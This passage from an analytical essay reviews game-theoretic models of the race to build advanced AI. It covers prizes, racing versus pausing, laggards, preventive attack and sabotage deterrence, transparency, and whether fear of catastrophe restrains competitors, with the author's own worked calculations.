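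In theory, at least, a decisive lead and a decisive prize multiply each other's effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and would all lose everything in a catastrophe. The prize adds to each company's reward for speed in proportion to

κ × π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If either is zero, the prize gives nobody a reason to hurry.

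In Gan's main example, the companies spend half of their computing power on making their models more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Halving κ cuts the share spent on capabilities to about 8 per cent and the risk to 49 per cent, and halving π has almost the same effect. If speed does not affect who gets the prize, the risk is 12 per cent.

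Gan takes the 75 per cent from a published scenario as an assumption, and chose κ so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The example therefore can't show how hard real companies race. It does show that companies can have a strong incentive to hurry even when a tiny lead wouldn't decide the race. With Gan's κ, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals still has only a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize.

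### Two states that can race or pause

Roussel and colleagues include both features in a model of two states developing superintelligence. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe, whoever caused it. *W* is the winner's advantage, and at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. It can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than total defeat. The 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow this.

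Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe (a safety level of *s* = 0.85). The paper bases this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers, none of which measured it directly. If a pausing state wins, there is no risk. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how much luck matters. Racing against a rival that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. A σ near zero means that the smallest lead settles who wins.

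In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always wins, however large σ is, so σ can only represent uncertainty about which state will win. The formula therefore does not support their description of σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, or their conclusion that states race more when they are sure it is.

A "pause" in this model is also closer to careful development, at whatever speed full safety allows, than to a halt, because a pausing state can still win. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence and its advantage. An agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence would have different payoffs.

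Suppose that the two states are level, that σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, and that both consider a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 3). If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.50. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82 per cent, but a risky victory is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so its expected payoff falls to 0.33. The other payoffs follow in the same way (own calculation from the paper's formulas):

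| This state's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by doing what the other does. Both would rather pause together than race together, but the worst outcome for either is to pause alone. The paper calls this game Trust.

Other values of *C* give other outcomes. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

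*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

Applying both conditions to both states gives four thresholds. When the states are level, *q* is one half for both, so the four thresholds reduce to two. With σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, these are 1.59 and 8.86 (own calculation, like the other figures from this model below). If *C* is below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does, an outcome the paper calls Preemption. If *C* is above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does, which is Safe Harmony. Values in between give Trust.

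A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. At *W* = 0.7 they are 0.81 and 5.91, so two states with *C* = 1.2 would certainly race for the larger prize but could both pause if competing for the smaller one. In each cell of the table, level states race regardless if *C* is below the first number and pause regardless if *C* is above the second. A dash marks a threshold below zero, which even a state with *C* = 0 exceeds.

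| σ | *W* = 0.3 | *W* = 0.7 | *W* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | –, – | 0.23, 1.22 | 0.76, 2.16 |
| 0.1 | –, 1.96 | 0.81, 5.91 | 1.59, 8.86 |
| 0.05 | –, 15.2 | 1.22, 36.9 | 2.17, 53.1 |

Further down each column, small leads matter more to who wins. The second number rises steeply, while the first rises slowly and, at *W* = 1, never exceeds 2.33. A sharper contest therefore makes pausing alone much more dangerous but does far less to stop two fearful states from pausing together, provided each is sure the other will pause. If luck matters enough, the pressure disappears. At σ = 1, level states pause even if the winner takes everything and they consider a catastrophe no worse than defeat.

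When the prize is small (the *W* = 0.3 column), no state in the table would race against a rival that paused, even where a tiny lead decides who wins, because the extra chance of winning is not worth a 15 per cent risk.

### When one state is ahead

If one state has a lead of 0.2 in capability, with σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1 as before, it wins 88 per cent of the time when both race or both pause. This frontrunner has little to gain by racing and will pause whatever its rival does if *C* is above 1.35. The laggard will pause when the frontrunner does only if *C* is above 3.56. At *C* = 3 the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

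The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. If it wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, so the overall risk is about 6 per cent.

| Frontrunner's lead | Both race (Preemption) | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Only the laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | – | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | – | above 4.31 |
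| 0.2 | *C* below 1.35 | – | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

A larger lead makes the outcome depend less on trust. At *C* = 5, evenly matched states might race or pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. If one state leads by 0.1 or 0.2, both will pause, because the frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

At *C* = 3, whether a lead is safer than a tie depends on how often level states would race. Level states run no risk if they trust each other and a 15 per cent risk if they don't. With a lead of 0.2, the risk is about 6 per cent, which trust does not remove. The lead is therefore safer only if level states would have raced more than 38 per cent of the time. A smaller prize would also solve the problem, because at *W* = 0.7 the laggard's threshold falls to 2.19 and both states pause.

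The frontrunner in this model lets its chance of total defeat rise from 12 to 38 per cent because racing would add too much risk of catastrophe. It is hard to imagine a government doing this. A real frontrunner would look for something in between, such as taking as many precautions as it could without letting its rival overtake it, but the model allows only two choices.

### Spending a lead on safety

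In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the frontrunner can compromise by choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*). With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1, which gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, which gives a 60 per cent chance. To reach a safety level of 0.85, which counts as racing in Roussel and colleagues' model, the frontrunner would need a lead of 0.85 if enmity is 1, or about 0.43 if it is 0.5 (own calculation).

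This arithmetic depends on the frontrunner being certain to win as long as it stays ahead. If luck plays a part, the laggard will sometimes win, and safety will then depend on the laggard's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that as the role of luck shrinks towards zero, the laggard chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which is 0.2 in the example with *e* = 0.5 and zero at full enmity. Even a careful frontrunner can therefore be in danger if a rival that has cut safety makes a lucky breakthrough.

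A frontrunner might even give up its lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and disaster is possible whenever the most capable system is ahead of that research. Under some conditions, the leader stops and lets its rival catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. The leader won't stop if safety research is too far behind, because it would lose too much growth while waiting and its existing system would remain dangerous during the wait.

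The leader's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the leader does better by slowing down if both companies will hold back once they are level. If the rival will race for ever, slowing down until the rival catches up lowers the leader's expected payoff by about 1.5 per cent (own calculation from the paper's figures), so the leader races.

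Their companies stand to lose only profits, which rise and fall smoothly with each company's capability. A state that believed in a decisive strategic advantage would find it much harder to give up a lead, because it could not regain it if its rival broke the understanding and got far enough ahead to dominate it.

### Whether victory ends the danger

A decisive victory could make the world safer in one respect, because the winner could stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. If the victory is less decisive, the loser will probably finish its own system too, and the world will face the risks from both.

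Emery-Xu and colleagues model a case in which the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's, and find that states choose less safety. If the two count equally, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and no state knows its own or its rival's capability, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted. This is because half of the benefit of its precautions now comes when its rival wins, and at full enmity a state doesn't care whether a rival's victory is safe.

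However, a prize that leaves the loser free to continue should also produce less enmity. In the same formula, the lower enmity outweighs the danger from the second system if *e* falls from 1 to below two-thirds. At *e* = 0.5, states choose 50 per cent more safety than in the decisive race, as long as neither case reaches total safety (own calculation). A decisive prize is therefore a poor way to limit the number of dangerous systems, unless losing a non-decisive race would be almost as frightening.

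### Whether the laggard gives up

A competitor that is far behind may stop trying. Economists explored this in models of patent races, in which companies spend money to be the first to make an invention. Fudenberg and Koh trace the idea to work by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985, in which companies watch and respond to each other's progress. A company that sees little hope of catching up can save money by dropping out, which gives the leader less reason to hurry. A company that is behind has more reason to stay if a single discovery might put it ahead.

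The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model never gives up in this way, because racing costs it nothing except safety. With *C* = 3 it still races when the frontrunner's lead is 0.5, although it then wins only 3 per cent of the time and the risk of catastrophe is below half a per cent (own calculation). Real laggards have to pay for chips, electricity and researchers. A laggard should drop out if

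(extra chance of winning) × (value of winning instead of losing) < cost of continuing.

Suppose staying in the race costs 1 unit. A company that values victory at 5 units should drop out when racing adds less than 20 percentage points to its chance of winning. A state that expects subjugation if it loses might value victory at 100 units, so it should keep racing until the gain falls below 1 point (own calculation). Fear of subjugation can keep a state in the race long after a company would have left, but it can't make racing worthwhile if racing doesn't improve the state's chance of winning.

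*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which states choose whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the laggard is weak, or the two states are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of getting ahead. In that case, the shared risk is highest while the laggard is close behind and falls when it draws level.

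Nuclear history includes examples of both responses. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not risk a race, while North Korea, which started from a weaker position and had more hostile relations, went ahead. That fits the idea that fear keeps a weak state in the race. But a nuclear weapon protects a state even if it gets one decades after others, so North Korea never had to come first. If the first superintelligence gave its owner lasting control of everyone else, finishing second would bring no benefit, and a state far behind would have less reason to keep building than North Korea had.

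Whether a state would give up also depends on what it thinks would happen next. If it trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it from the winner, it can stop racing without expecting to be subjugated. But if it expects AI to make those weapons useless, it has much more to lose, and would probably give up only if it were very far behind or had some other way to protect itself.

There is a little evidence about how people behave when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants for races of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could choose Safe to advance one step or Unsafe to advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending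 on the group.

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. They looked at the effect of falling behind only after this prediction had failed.

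The experiment gives modest support to the idea that falling behind encourages recklessness, but the effect is rather fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (own calculation from the published coefficients). That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left first-round choices out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same coefficients suggest that being further ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment also can't show when a laggard would quit, because nobody could save money by dropping out.

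### What competitors know about each other

A laggard can give up only if it knows it is far behind. This helps explain why Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, unless small leads are very decisive.

States in a close race are more tempted to cut safety when luck matters less. If two states are level and small leads count for a lot (σ = 0.1), a state that gives up 0.1 of safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. If luck matters more (σ = 0.5), the same cut raises it only to 55 per cent (own calculation). As luck becomes more important, states in a close public race quickly become more careful. States that don't know how close the race is respond much more slowly, because they weren't counting on a narrow victory.

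Secrecy can prevent a race between near equals. Emery-Xu and colleagues' example is South Africa, which secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Other countries suspected a programme but didn't know how advanced it was, and none of South Africa's rivals hurried to match it. The case fits the theory only loosely, because South Africa finished its first weapon 34 years after the United States and was hardly a near equal of the superpowers. Its neighbours may also have been unable to respond even if they had known about the weapons.

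A frontrunner would like to reveal a large lead to discourage its rivals and hide a small one. But if every frontrunner did this, rivals would take silence as a sign that the lead was small. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat what states know as fixed and don't model the choice of what to reveal, which they leave to later work.

Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can hold back because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. A company that can hide a new AI model from its rival for a while can build a bigger lead before the rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint survives only if each company would discover the other's cheating soon enough.

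Both results can be true. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their precautions once, so ignorance can only stop them from reacting to a close race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other continuously, and each needs to see that the other is still cooperating. Hiding a narrow lead may calm rivals who have no hope of cooperating, but where cooperation is possible, it would deprive them of the evidence they need to trust each other.

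## Preventive attack and sabotage against a leader

Instead of racing or giving up, a laggard that fears domination can try to stop the frontrunner by force. A preventive attack is war or sabotage begun now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses such attacks on AI projects in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker could fire missiles at data centres, hack their computers, cut off their electricity or assassinate researchers. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against rivals' nuclear programmes. A frontrunner might also attack first, to keep others from catching up.

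### The commitment problem

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments that understand this still go to war. One of his answers was that a state that is growing stronger can't commit to offering good terms later, because once it is strong it will have little reason to keep its promise and nobody will be able to enforce it. Its rival therefore has to compare war now with the terms it could get later, when it is weaker. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several other explanations of war to the same inability to commit, which becomes a severe problem when power shifts far and fast.

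An example with numbers shows how large the shift has to be (own calculation throughout). Suppose two states are dividing resources worth 100 units. Of these, 10 arrive before the frontrunner's AI is ready and 90 afterwards. If the states fight now, each has an even chance of winning and keeping everything, but the war destroys a fifth of the resources. Fighting now is therefore worth

0.5 × 80 = 40

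to the laggard. If it waits, the most the frontrunner can offer today is all 10 of the early units. Once the AI is ready, the laggard can still threaten a war over the other 90, which would leave 72 for the winner. If its chance of winning is then *p*, this threat is worth 72*p*, and the frontrunner has no reason to offer more. Waiting is worth at most

10 + 72*p*,

which is less than 40 if *p* is below about 42 per cent. Once the laggard expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 8 percentage points, no offer made today can prevent war.

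Suppose *p* will fall to 20 per cent. The two states could share everything equally and have 50 each, which is better for both than the 40 they expect from war. But the laggard's half would include 45 of the later units, and once its AI is ready, the frontrunner can keep the peace by giving up only 14.4 of them. The laggard can foresee this, so it doesn't believe a promise of an equal split, and it attacks.

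The laggard attacks if its future chance of winning would fall below the threshold shown in the table. This threshold depends on how much a war destroys and on how much the states have available to share before power shifts.

| Share of resources that war destroys | 10 units arrive before the shift | 30 units arrive before the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 18% |
| 40% | 37% | Never attacks |
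| 60% | 28% | Never attacks |
| 80% | Never attacks | Never attacks |

A slower shift is safer because the frontrunner can offer more while the laggard is still able to accept or refuse. The laggard is also less tempted to start a war that would be more destructive. If a nuclear war would destroy nearly everything, the laggard in this example would not start one even to escape total defeat, although a government that considered subjugation worse than ruin might. Sabotage does far less harm to the attacker, so a much smaller shift in power could provoke it.

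### Uncertainty about the rival's progress

The laggard in the example knows what is coming. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines what happens when a state doesn't know whether its rival is building a powerful new weapon. If the state can see the rival start, its threat to attack will deter the rival from starting, and peace will hold. But if the rival can build in secret, it may hope to finish before anyone notices, and the state, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro illustrate the argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

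With the same numbers, an attacker might need little evidence. Suppose the laggard isn't sure whether the frontrunner is about to make a breakthrough, which would cut the laggard's chance of winning a later war from 50 per cent to 10. If the laggard gets all 10 early units either way, waiting is worth 17.2 with a breakthrough and 46 without one. It will attack if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 21 per cent. A laggard that correctly puts the chance at 25 per cent will therefore attack, and three times out of four the war will be needless (own calculation).

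### Why a false belief is enough

The laggard's decision depends on its own estimate of how close the frontrunner is, even if that estimate is wrong. Mueller concludes that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the speed of the technology. Even if Fearon is right that AI won't let anyone safely disarm a nuclear state, a government that fears he is wrong might attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

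*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes preventive war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, which creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders need to know how powerful AI might become in order to prepare for it, but knowing may make them readier to attack. Mueller advises a frontrunner with a nervous rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its military. He admits that the American government has little control over this, since companies have good reasons to make large claims to attract investors.

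Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically powerful system. Because players don't suffer the consequences of war, the game is some evidence that people readily think of attacking, but not that a real government would attack.

Real governments may also see the race differently. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it can and put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no imminent defeat. A government with that view has little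 reason to attack, but it could quickly change its mind if one project suddenly pulled ahead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

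According to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also predict that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will respond with cyberattacks on the rival's data centres or even strikes on its computing and energy supplies. Mazarr adds that, besides sabotage, the three want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to remain competitive themselves.

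For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see the project, disable it, do so in time and avoid a wider war.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too big to keep secret. But it is much harder to see how close such a project is to success. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no visible equivalent of a missile count, because the important progress is in data, private code and computing centres. Mazarr doubts that spies could learn enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

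Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI in general are so similar and so entangled that inspectors could check compliance only by intruding on military and industrial secrets. Their description seems more accurate for now, since the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to the public. Katzke and Futerman could still be right about a future government project separate from the commercial laboratories.

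Whether rivals could disable the project depends on its size. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hacking might be easier, but a company can keep copies of a model in several places, so an attack on one data centre may not destroy it. Defenders can also harden buildings, spread out their computers and hide them. But Mueller warns that defences may have little value if they leave gaps, because the attacker will choose the weakest point.

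Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. If a laggard is six months behind and carries out one attack a year that sets the frontrunner back three months, it needs two years to catch up (own calculation). If AI started to improve itself rapidly within those two years, the sabotage would probably have failed. Mazarr adds that a frontrunner that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it. The threat of sabotage might therefore lead a frontrunner to hurry.

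Avoiding escalation is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the others. A missile attack on American data centres would be obvious, and the attacker would have to fear nuclear retaliation. A hidden attack is safer for the attacker and, as Mueller says, difficult to deter, since the victim may not know whom to punish. But he notes that attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage. Stopping a project for good would therefore probably require an attack that risks war, since a safer one would probably delay the project by only a few months.

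### The main objections and the replies to them

Mazarr thinks that MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of what kept the nuclear peace. Each superpower knew that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither had a reason to strike first. Under MAIM, each side would constantly be ready to strike first, based on uncertain reports about the other's research. He and two colleagues at RAND fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

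A government that retaliated after a nuclear attack would at least know that the attack had happened, but one that carried out a MAIM threat would have to judge that a rival's research was about to become intolerable. Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars in the second situation.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to their critics that the coercion comes from the state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as the strategic situation does, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too.

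Self-defence is a reasonable justification for an attack if a rival really is bidding for dominance, but it doesn't help a government find out whether the rival is doing so. Changing norms could help more. If the great powers agreed publicly on what counts as a bid for dominance, each would know which projects to avoid, and a mistaken attack would be less likely. They would still need a way to check each other's projects, and states that trusted each other enough to arrange that might not need to threaten sabotage.

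States might also sabotage each other even if none of them was bidding for dominance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or a preemptive strike makes this worse, although shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument requires states to hold sabotage in reserve as a punishment. If each state benefits from sabotaging its rival anyway, a state that shows restraint will still be sabotaged, so the threat can't deter anything.

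### Whether a race for dominance defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual assumptions behind racing for superintelligence imply that racing could provoke a war. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, China and Russia will see an American project as a threat to their existence, and they may rationally risk a limited war to stop it. Some advocates of American leadership have given both countries grounds for worry. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to American supremacy after the Cold War.

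They see three ways a state could race without much danger of attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The state might keep its project secret, though they think this is probably impossible. Or its rivals might think they could still win.

A rival that expects to win has little reason to attack, but both sides can expect to win only when the race is close, which is also when they have the most reason to neglect safety precautions. A frontrunner with a large lead in capability can take precautions and still stay ahead, but it is more likely to provoke an attack.

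Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower democratic institutions at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust game, in which each would hold back if it were sure that the others would too.

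The argument for preventive attack holds even if superintelligence would not bring complete domination. In the bargaining example, a laggard attacked when its chance of winning was about to fall from 50 to 41 per cent, far short of subjugation, but only because war would destroy a fairly small share of the resources. If war would destroy 60 per cent of them, the chance had to fall below 28 per cent before the laggard would attack, and if it would destroy 80 per cent, no shift was large enough. So the danger of attack between nuclear powers depends as much on whether they think they can keep the fighting limited as on how far power will shift.

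The other two dangers depend even less on complete domination, since an AI system could escape its makers' control or help a ruler suppress opponents without defeating a foreign nuclear power. However, the case for racing also weakens if winning would bring a smaller advantage, so the argument is strongest against people who think the United States must race because the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

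Calling such a race "self-defeating" is slightly misleading, because a state that expects its rival to race anyway may still do best to race too. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and propose inspections that would let each side check that the other has no superintelligence project. If the inspections failed, their argument about the race's dangers would still hold, but a state that stopped alone might be in greater danger than if it kept racing.

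### Faster and more open progress

Kreps shares these fears but thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or how they will react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertain period could be long. Moving through it faster, with enough openness for the main governments to follow each other's progress, could therefore make war less likely.

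Kreps suggests that governments could monitor published test results, the amount of computing power in use and the electricity that data centres consume, without asking companies to publish their code. AGI might then help by showing leaders how a rival would probably interpret a blockade or a military exercise. She recognises that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage, but thinks countries could proceed in small steps that others can verify.

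Openness would prevent some mistaken attacks, because the laggard in the earlier example would have no reason to start a war if it could see that no breakthrough was coming. But if it saw that one was coming, it would become more certain that it had to attack. Debs and Monteiro's result supports Kreps better, because a frontrunner that knew its rivals were watching might not begin a project that they would attack. Openness would then keep the peace, though by making the threat of war more effective.

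The argument for speed is weaker. If the chance of war is 2 per cent in each uncertain year, the total risk over 20 years is 33 per cent, and shortening the period to 5 years cuts it to 10 per cent. But if moving four times as fast also makes each year four times as dangerous, the risk over the 5 years is 34 per cent, which removes the advantage (own calculation). The commitment problem is a reason to expect faster progress to make each year more dangerous, because a sudden shift in power leaves less time to bargain. Transparency without acceleration would keep most of the appeal of Kreps's proposal.

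### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, propose that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it first. Inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. If rivals can't gain much by attacking and the United States can cope with losing a temporary lead, both sides have less reason to panic.

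Mazarr recommends a similar approach, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He doesn't expect promises alone to be enough, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI and much stronger protection for power grids and other essential services. Jackson (2026) also argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be central to a competitive national strategy, so governments can treat it as a way to compete as well as a precaution.

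This approach suits a gradual transition best. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields, which would give defenders time to adapt. If he is wrong and one project gains a decisive advantage within months, redundant data centres and a secure power grid may not protect other states.

Riding out the transition also conflicts with MAIM. A frontrunner that protects its data centres well enough to survive sabotage takes away its rivals' means of stopping it. In his earlier chapter, Mueller acknowledges the general problem that a state can't make itself as safe as possible from attack and also stay vulnerable to reassure others. He thinks many protective measures would frighten nobody, because they add nothing to a state's power to attack. That is probably true of backup generators, but less so of measures that would let a bid for dominance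 continue under attack. A rival that was counting on sabotage might strike before those defences were finished.

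## Whether fear of catastrophe restrains a race

Competitors may hold back without any threat from a rival, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. The more this fear restrains them, the more disputes about the danger matter, since a competitor that stops believing in the danger loses a reason to be careful. Convincing competitors that AI is harmless would change little if they would race at full speed however frightened they were.

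In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states will both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. Other researchers disagree, and one argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. They differ mainly on whether a rival might also hold back when one competitor does, and whether that competitor's restraint makes the world any safer.

### When the danger outweighs the prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. One of them builds AGI first and gets *A*. The other gets a smaller amount, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates,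 both pay *c*, the expected cost of a catastrophe. One country's payoffs are then:

| This country's pace | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings on the cost *c*. It gains by accelerating if

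(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The race is then a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the gain, the race becomes a trust game (the paper calls it a coordination game), because when both countries are careful, neither would benefit from accelerating alone.

Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. Accelerating against a careful rival then gains a country 1.6 before the cost of catastrophe. With *c* = 1, a country whose rival holds back gets 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by holding back too, so both accelerate and each ends up with 5. With *c* = 3, accelerating alone yields only 4.6, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back and keep their 6. How much fear restraint requires depends on the prize. If second place were worth 9, a cost just above 0.2 would make restraint stable, but if it were worth nothing, the cost would have to exceed 2 (own calculation).

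Fear has no effect on a country that expects its rival to accelerate. Both payoffs in the right-hand column include *c*, so its size doesn't affect which payoff is higher. Even at *c* = 100, the country loses 94 by accelerating and 95.6 by holding back, so it accelerates (own calculation). This is why Abraham and colleagues think a shared fear of catastrophe will help only if each country can check what the other is doing.

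They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose that each country picks one pace and keeps to it, that *c* = 1, and that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. If a careful country earns 0.1 a year more than it would by accelerating, perhaps because customers trust its products, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. If it earns 0.2 a year less, restraint is stable only if *c* exceeds 3.4 (own calculation). A long wait for AGI therefore encourages restraint only if a country earns more in the meantime by being careful than by accelerating.

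Countries that can change pace during the race can also sustain restraint by each threatening to speed up permanently if the other does. When AGI is far enough away, this threat works as long as two careful countries earn more before it arrives than two racing ones.

### Why a larger catastrophe might make no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the moment when two countries in a race must decide whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the countries divide a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. If it isn't, each country suffers a loss of *D*. The payoffs are

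leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

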